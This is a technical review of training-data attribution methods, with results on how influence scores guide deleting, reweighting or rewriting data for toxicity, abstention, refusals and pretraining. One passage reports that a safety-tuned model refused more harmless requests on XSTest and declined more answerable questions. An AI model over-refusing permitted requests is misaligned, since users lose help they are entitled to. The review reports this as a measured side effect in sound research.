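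In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and full retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from the straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion of the matrix. The other three arise because the estimate and the retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained model. Damping keeps the estimate close to that model but does not apply to retraining. When the model has not finished learning, part of the change comes from further training. For most of the neural networks tested, these three differences were at least ten times as large as the calculation errors.

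The usual estimate therefore approximates something else, which Bae and colleagues call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the finished model's parameters and $f(\theta, x)$ the model's prediction for input $x$. For the removal of $z$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

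The divergence $D_i$ is zero when the new prediction equals the finished model's prediction and grows as the two predictions move apart. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. In effect, the PBRF makes the finished model unlearn one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of five networks that classify handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss:

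| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, chance can easily produce correlations of up to 0.4 in either direction, so the estimates have no detectable relation to the results of retraining from scratch. They can still help find mislabelled examples, because a wrong label also stands out when the model unlearns it. But they are a poor substitute for the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between two models trained from scratch.

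### Adding up gradients during training

One way to avoid the assumption of a minimum is to follow the training run itself. The one-step formula for proxy models applies here too: a small training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the test loss by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z,\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$. TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, adds up this quantity over checkpoints saved during training:

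$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t).$$

A positive score here means the example helped. The calculation needs every training example's gradient at every checkpoint but no Hessian. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses a variant of the same sum.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the model changes over time. It therefore does not estimate what would happen without a given example. If two examples teach the same thing and the model sees one slightly earlier, TracIn gives the earlier one most of the credit, although removing it would change little because the model would still learn the same thing from the other. TracIn's sum can also overrate unusual examples with very large gradients, according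 to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

Shapley values can be computed in a similar way. Exact Data Shapley requires retraining on many subsets of the data, but in 2025 Wang, Mittal and colleagues proposed a method that uses a single run. At each step, it divides the fall in validation loss among the examples in the batch. Under the straight-line approximation, an example contributes the same amount to whichever subset of the batch it joins, so its Shapley value for that step is its own gradient term, as in TracIn. A more accurate version also includes interactions between examples in the same batch. The method can add little computation because training already computes most of the gradients. The resulting values apply to one particular run and are not averaged over the models that other datasets would have produced.

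### Approximating the curvature

Other researchers keep the influence formula and look for ways to handle its matrix, the Hessian, with less computation. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews two main solutions. One of them, LiSSA, starts from the test gradient and repeatedly improves its estimate without ever building the matrix. This often takes thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

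EK-FAC handles each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the Gauss–Newton matrix by combining two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and the two smaller ones have $10^6$ each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each eigenvector of the combined matrix. Once fitted, the approximation can be reused for any number of test examples, but unlike LiSSA's, its error does not shrink with more computation.

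*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It estimated the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) because the classical definition of influence is undefined when the Hessian has no inverse.

TrackStar, designed for pretraining data, compresses gradients with random projections and uses the compressed gradients to approximate the Hessian. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared a reduced version of TrackStar with other methods on a small language model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. They took the 20 examples each method rated most influential for a generated sentence, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The average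 change was 10 per cent for TrackStar, 9 per cent for random examples and 68 per cent for a keyword search. The reduced version left out the part of the Hessian correction that depends on the query, so the result may not apply to the full method. The test also favours text that shares words with the sentence, even if the original model would have generated the sentence without that text.

### Learning from retrained models

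A *datamodel* estimates influence with a statistical fit instead of a derivation. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on a test example. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output based on which training examples were in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its estimated influence, averaged over the subsets and the randomness of training. The same models can be used for every test example, but 50,000 training examples require 50,000 coefficients, so the method needs very many training runs.

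TRAK, from 2023, is designed to make similar predictions with far fewer models. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which makes the influence formula manageable, and compresses the gradients by random projection. It then averages the results over several models. With $k$ models, $N$ training examples and $n$ test examples, it requires $k(N+n)$ gradients.

### Differentiating through the whole run

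A training run is a long chain of calculations, so in principle one can differentiate the final test loss with respect to the weight of every example at the start. Suppose a run of $T$ steps uses plain gradient descent, and we leave example $z$ out of the update at step $s$. The final test loss then changes by approximately

$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

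TracIn leaves out the product, which carries the change made at step $s$ through all the later steps, each of which may shrink, enlarge or redirect it. In the four-number example, where the Hessian is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining change at every later step, so only 0.5 per cent is left after 50 steps. Similar shrinking may explain why the effect of a single passage faded in the language models that Speck and Shepard trained.

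*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the weights of the training examples. The algorithm starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and works backwards one step at a time. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the loss, then calculates how the loss depended on the parameters before the step. This requires the model's state at every step. Storing all of these states would take too much space, so the program saves only some checkpoints and reruns the training between them to recover the other states (*GUILD*, 2026).

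In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each test example. Its predictions are for one particular model, with the starting parameters and data order held fixed. Training must also be *smooth*, meaning a small change in the weights cannot make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot trace the effect of data used in those steps.

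| Method | What one computes | Main cost | Change whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Gradient similarity, summed over checkpoints | All gradients at every checkpoint | None; it divides credit for the actual run |
| Shapley values in one run | Shares of each step's progress | Somewhat more than ordinary training | Leaving examples out of single steps |
| EK-FAC, TrackStar | Gradient similarity, corrected for curvature | All gradients, plus fitting the curvature | Slight reweighting, staying near the finished model |
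| Datamodels | Regression on retrained models | Very many training runs | Random deletions, on average over runs |
| TRAK | Influence in a linear approximation | All gradients for several models | Random deletions, on average over runs |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative of the run | 3 to 5 training runs per test example | Slight reweighting, in one fixed run |

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now usually judge these methods by the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS):

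1. They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1 per cent.
2. They train a model on each subset and measure its output $f(S_j)$, usually the loss on one test example.
3. They compute the prediction $\hat f(S_j)$ by adding up the estimated effects of the examples left out.
4. They take the rank correlation between predictions and measurements:

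$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[\hat f(S_1), \dots, \hat f(S_m)\big],\ \big[f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\big]\Big).$$

They then average the result over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions are no better than guesses.

Predicted effects can be the wrong size even when the score is high. If we remove each possible pair in turn from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence estimates of the change in the mean are all half the true change. They are still in the right order, so the score is 1. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predictions against real losses, they had to rescale those from TRAK and EK-FAC, which were the wrong order of magnitude, but not those from MAGIC.

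MAGIC also ranked the models far better. With 1 per cent of the data removed, it scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the older methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, while the older methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which predicts the average over training runs, because the test used models with a fixed seed. Even a perfect prediction of the average could miss how a single run differs from it.

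The most recent scores come from Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, who also tried to reduce MAGIC's cost. A backward pass can measure the influences on any weighted combination of test examples, so they used 100 passes to estimate the influences on 500 test examples. Their method MAGE chooses combinations that recover as much as possible of the whole table of influences. SPELL, their other method, gives every test example equal importance. They checked the predictions against 300 retrained models for each share of the data removed:

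| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The language model has 92 million parameters, and the scores cover only its fine-tuning on 2,048 short passages, which is a much easier case than training a classifier from scratch on 50,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10, MAGE recovered the table of influences with an error of 16 per cent, against 78 per cent for SPELL, but predicted retraining less well than SPELL did. A few test examples with very large influences dominate that error, whereas the LDS counts every test example equally. The methods that use less computation also need an extra forward pass for each backward pass, so they save somewhat less than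 four fifths of the work.

### Groups that belong together

All these scores are for random deletions, but a developer is more likely to remove a whole website or everything by one author. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, notes that almost all attribution methods assume *additivity*, meaning that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members. Additivity can work well for a random 1 per cent of a large dataset, which rarely contains many examples that depend on each other. It may fail for closely related examples, because removing some of them can have little effect until all are gone. Even for random deletions, MAGIC's scores fall as the share removed grows, and Ilyas and Engstrom found clearly worse predictions at 20 per cent than at 1 per cent.

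Gunn's alternative uses higher derivatives, which describe how the effects of examples combine. There are far too many of these to store, so the algorithm records them only along random directions during training. Gunn proves that the predictions can be made as accurate as desired, assuming the higher derivatives shrink fast enough. The computation and storage required grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 would require about 100 times the computation of ordinary training and storage for about 100 models, and an error of 0.01 would require about 10,000 times the computation and storage for about 10,000 models. So far, Gunn has checked the assumption only in small experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

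### Where path-based estimates go wrong

MAGIC avoids most approximations by redoing the calculation for every test example. Other methods that follow the training path use less computation but have to simplify. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (May 2026) measured the errors that arise when such methods estimate the effect of leaving one example out of a single update, with the rest of the run unchanged. They trace the errors to three causes: formulas that do not match the training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and rounding and other small hardware irregularities, which caused only small errors.

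The main mismatch involves the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW. This optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale each parameter's step. An example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this and compared its predictions with actual retraining, using rank correlation:

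| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula improved the estimates in every case, but the learning rate mattered as much. At the highest rate, the corrected estimate for the image network was six times better than the old one but still nearly useless. Larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. Estimates were therefore much more accurate for examples used near the end of training than for those used early. Small learning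 rates made proxy models more reliable for a related reason. A developer can choose a proxy's learning rate freely, but lowering the rate of the model under study would produce a different model.

Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. For two small image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation with the true error of between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could use them to decide which influence scores to distrust, although nobody has yet shown that the method works for large language models.

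### When the target is a distribution

Most derivations ignore run-to-run variation and treat training as a procedure that turns a dataset into one model. If $f$ is the output of a retrained model and $\hat f$ is the prediction, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first part of the error. The second part comes from the random seeds, and no knowledge of the data can remove it. MAGIC makes it zero by fixing the seed, which suits a developer who wants to know why an existing model behaves as it does. A developer who plans to train a new model needs the average over seeds. Running MAGIC on several models with different seeds and averaging the results would provide this, but ten seeds would take 30 to 50 times the compute of one training run for every test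 example.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should consider the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce. An example can change the average output, the spread of outputs, or both. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score based on averages would miss most of the neighbouring point's importance, as would the LDS when it compares averages over runs.

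Noise in retraining, as well as error in the estimates, may explain why influence estimates match leave-one-out retraining poorly. Training produces a different model on each run, and removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of these models very slightly. A single retrained model is one random draw from that distribution. If the removal shifts the average result by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it before the shift is twice its standard error. For a shift of a thousandth of the standard deviation, it takes about 8 million of each.

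Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions need weaker assumptions than the classical derivation suggests, since the loss may have many minima. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles into one of these minima, the exact derivative computed through the training run approaches the influence formula, apart from movement along directions in which the loss is flat. In a test with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered. The result applies to models trained long enough to settle, but developers of large language models usually stop training well before that.

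## What happens when influence scores guide changes to the data

Researchers usually check influence scores against the effects of random deletions, but developers use the scores to choose which data to delete, repeat or rewrite. That works only if the highest-scoring data shaped the behaviour in question and changing that data affects the model as the scores predict. Retraining experiments show that scores can identify relevant data but still poorly predict the effect of changing it.

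### Looking for the sentences that taught a rule

To test whether high scores identify the right data, researchers need a behaviour whose source is known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created such cases by removing from the training text every sentence in which a parser detected one of four English constructions. They then trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. The models were built like GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

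Each test was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. For models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing training sentences with words like "anymore", which need a negative, lowered accuracy on those words from 86 to 54 per cent (guessing gives 50). The researchers kept only the pairs that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. They did the same for facts, for example by removing sentences that name both Warsaw and Poland.

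For each pair, they scored about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one. They used three methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction). For comparison they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction or fact:

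| What the sentences taught | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | up to 86% | lower |
| Words like "anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on the constructions, TrackStar did best on the facts, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall. BM25 got a perfect score on "himself" because the two test sentences differ only in that word, so subtracting one from the other leaves only that word to search for. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts, where it leaves only the name of the answer, and BM25 did much better there when it used the correct sentence alone. A developer would normally have only the correct sentence, and the influence methods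 did worse on "anymore" and "himself" when limited to it.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but a model can still learn from it to match a pronoun to "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten named both parts of the fact, and 66 per cent named just one. Some of the sentences naming just one part may be part of the reason the model knew the fact, since the researchers had also removed many sentences of that kind. Other high-scoring sentences look like a side effect of the scoring. Fragments without a full verb, such as a city and a date, made up 22 per cent, and they rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length.

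The facts were also hard to isolate. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model answered 20.5 per cent correctly and the filtered model still answered 17.3 per cent correctly. The filtered model lost 261 facts, so it must have gained about 160 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can help by taking away a plausible wrong answer. But they trained each model with only one seed, so chance may explain many of the changes in both directions, and some of the 261 facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

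### When keyword search beats gradients

Earlier studies disagree about whether keyword search or gradients are better at tracing facts, and the studies differ in so many ways that the reason for the disagreement is unclear. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents.

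With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of its top 50 were correct, and EK-FAC's figure fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question cut TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function's name appears in the question and in every document about it.

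Part of this decline may be correct, since the leave-one-out effect of a redundant document is close to zero. Finding every source of a fact requires a measure other than the leave-one-out effect.

Yu and colleagues also found a flaw that they could fix. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

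$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The expression on the right is the gradient of the token's log-odds, multiplied by $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a token the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens barely count. Using the log-odds gradient instead, and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

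They then tested the log-odds gradient on an existing collection of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK, and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC with both changes. Using influence scores to choose which documents to delete can therefore work for facts that a model learns from a limited set of documents.

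Keyword search loses its advantage when the wording no longer matches. In *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 50 results from BM25, a keyword search method, then contained 24 per cent of the supporting documents, compared with 58 per cent for normalised gradient similarity. Comparing the model's internal activations, which takes less compute than comparing gradients, found 55 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, gradients and activations both found 63 per cent.

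Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They measured how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type, such as two that use gradients. Between types, only keyword and text-embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. The study doesn't test which ranking is right, but a good result for one type of method is weak evidence that another type works. A method that needs little compute may therefore be a poor substitute for a more demanding one of a different type.

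### Removing toxic text

Toxicity is a harder case than a single fact because many documents each contribute a little to it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score each document by its influence on a set of toxic continuations, then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch.

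Deleting up to 10 per cent of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half cut it by 33 per cent, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text got 21 per cent worse and its accuracy at completing passages fell by 13 per cent. Losing half of any training set would cause some of that damage.

Coalson and colleagues traced the failure partly to the unit of scoring. A long document may contain one toxic sentence, and common words such as "the" can raise its score without having anything to do with toxicity. They made several changes:

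- They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic continuations from its influence on toxic ones, which cancels much of the effect of common words.
- They scored tokens separately and looked for documents with many tokens in the top 1 per cent.
- From these documents they selected the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of all tokens.
- They kept the selected tokens in the data but trained the model to avoid them.

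If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to token $j$, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j.$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens. These tokens stay in the input as context for the tokens that follow.

According to Matlin and colleagues' review of the experiment, this cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. However, the method differs from document deletion in both the scores it uses and what it does with the toxic text. Better scores probably helped, but training against toxic text is also a much stronger intervention than leaving it out, because the new loss trains the model to avoid toxicity, which it could otherwise still learn from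 whatever toxic text remains.

Scoring the billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one H100 chip. Using the 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected with that model also worked for larger models.

For simply finding unsafe examples, a trained classifier is often the better tool. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and asked each method to rank them. They then made the task harder by adding examples in which the user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above all the others. The last three rows use a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

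| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Activation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The refusals hardly affected the best classifiers, but the attribution methods often mistook refusals for unsafe examples because the two look so alike. With an 8-billion-parameter model, activation similarity scored 0.99 on the easier task but 0.59 on the harder one. The test suits classifiers because their developers trained them to recognise the kind of content that counts as unsafe here. Influence scores might be more useful for finding harmful data that no classifier has been trained to detect.

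### Why rewriting can work where deletion fails

In fine-tuning, a developer can also keep a question and change its answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with deleting the same examples or giving them extra weight. The paper studies *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false assumption.

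They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to estimate each example's influence on abstention. They took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. In separate runs, they deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with general statements that the model cannot answer the question. They did the same to random groups of 1,600 and kept the data order fixed.

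Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects, no more reliable than those for random examples. Sometimes they moved abstention in the opposite direction from the prediction, and trying other weights produced no steady trend. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
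|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting examples chosen by influence beat rewriting random ones by 1.9 to 15.6 points. The models also declined more questions they should have answered, though their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Rewriting more examples had a larger effect, but deleting or doubling more of them did not.

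The contrast is just as clear for refusing harmful requests. These are percentages for OLMo2-7B on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Higher is safer, and the model trained on the original data scored 79.2:

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
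| Rewrite answers as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite answers as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Deleting the highest-scoring examples and deleting the lowest-scoring ones gave identical results, although the influence estimates implied that the first would make the model less safe and the second would make it safer. In the last row, teaching the model to comply did about as much damage with random examples as with the highest-scoring ones, so the choice of examples does not always matter. The safest model in the table did worse on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, with its score falling from 51.6 to 25.2.

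Deleting an example removes one small effect on the parameters, and the other 62,400 examples may push them in the same direction anyway. Doubling an example's weight strengthens its effect, but this can't do much if the original answer has little to do with abstention. Rewriting the answer replaces the original effect with a new one. Luo and colleagues checked this by recomputing the influence estimates with the new answers while keeping the questions, the model and the curvature fixed. The estimates rose for every group, and those of the lowest-scoring examples changed from negative to positive.

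The scores still helped, because they identified questions where a different answer would teach the model something about abstention. Many of these questions were unanswerable, and some of their original answers should have been refusals but weren't. In tests with OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by EK-FAC score gave larger lasting effects than choosing them by TRAK, plain gradient similarity, high loss or a direct measure of how unanswerable a question looks from the model's activations. But ranking examples by the size of the score and ignoring its sign also worked well, even though the sign predicts whether an example helps or harms. The evidence for using these scores to find examples worth editing is therefore better than the evidence for using them to predict the effect of deleting those examples.

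### An effect on timing

Deletion and repetition can also change how fast a model learns something without changing the final result. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated which pretraining samples most influenced these heads while the heads were forming.

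Removing samples chosen by influence, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Yet the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models. The heads still partly developed when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples, so no small group of examples was essential. A developer would therefore have found the scores accurate if they tested the models halfway through training, but useless if they tested only the finished models.

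### Choosing pretraining data by its effect on the model

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) provides the best evidence that attribution can improve a whole training set. Its method, an example of *model-aware selection*, chooses the text that it predicts will most reduce the model's loss on some target tasks, whereas most filters choose text that resembles a good source. The method uses TRAK to fit a datamodel for each target question, averages the coefficients, and keeps the text with the best averages.

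Engstrom and colleagues applied it to 217 million pieces of web text from C4 and trained 125-million-parameter models on 6 billion tokens each. The selected data lowered the loss more than random data did on all four target tasks. These models matched or beat a larger model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Two filters that selected text resembling the target tasks did not reliably beat random selection.

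Performance fell as the selection expanded to include lower-ranked text, and for one task, training on the lowest-ranked text gave worse results than training on random text. A linear datamodel doesn't account for overlap between pieces of text, but here it still found better data than random selection did.

In a more general test, they chose text for three target tasks together and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on it. On a varied set of other benchmarks, these models did as well as models trained on random text with twice the compute. However, scoring the text also takes compute. Each piece has 1,024 tokens, so computing even one gradient for every piece requires processing about 220 billion tokens, 37 times as many as one of the small training runs used. As with fine-tuning data, scoring is therefore easier to justify when many runs can share the scores.

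Later tests have found smaller gains. MATES, a model-aware method from 2024, trains a small model to predict influence and updates it as the main model learns. Jiao and colleagues compared it with other methods by taking a 1-billion-parameter model at two points in its pretraining and training it for 200 more steps on text that each method selected. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks:

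| Selection | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Compute, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 1 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6 | 50.3 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational text | 47.7 | 50.6 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection by at most about a point. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them without repeated runs. Each method had a setting for how strictly to prefer high scores, and the table uses the best value for each. With a bad value, some attribution methods did worse than random selection. The short test may understate the value of methods like MATES, which can adapt their choices over a long run. Even so, gradient similarity took 11 times the compute and did no better than a keyword search.

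In the same tests, simple methods did better in fine-tuning. The gradient method LESS scored slightly below the average of three random selections on all three target tasks, while RDS+, which compares activations, beat that average on two tasks and equalled it on the third.

### Turning scores into rules about data

Matlin and colleagues accept that a ranking of documents may not justify the computation it requires, because it applies only to the data and model that produced it. They argue that researchers should use attribution to discover *why* some data help, by identifying a property they can test on new data. If documents with a certain structure help, researchers can search the next collection for that structure with a filter that needs little compute and no further gradients.

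In a small example, Chen and colleagues found that the samples with the most influence on induction heads were full of repeated patterns, often from XML or LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. They used their results from the smallest model to generate artificial text with similar patterns. This text made induction heads appear sooner in the larger models too.

Moving from a score to a rule involves several different claims, and Matlin and colleagues set out the evidence that each one needs:

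| Question | Evidence needed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That these data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain it? | A comparison of the documents' content, wording and structure, with rival explanations considered | That the model really depends on the property someone noticed |
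| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in making them | That predicting attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Does changing the data help? | An experiment that isolates the change and also checks for harm to other abilities | That the explanation was right, or that the change will help elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's internal workings? | A separately tested account that links data, activations and behaviour | That it identifies the best data to use next |

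A developer does not have to answer these questions in order. Engstrom and colleagues showed that their data selection helped but could not explain why, since some of the most useful text for two of the tasks looked like nonsense. Coalson and colleagues showed that training against certain tokens reduces toxicity, and suggested a property those tokens share. But they used the same web text for every model size, so they did not test whether the property would identify harmful tokens in a new collection. They also did not test whether a toxicity classifier that takes little compute would do as well for the same total compute.

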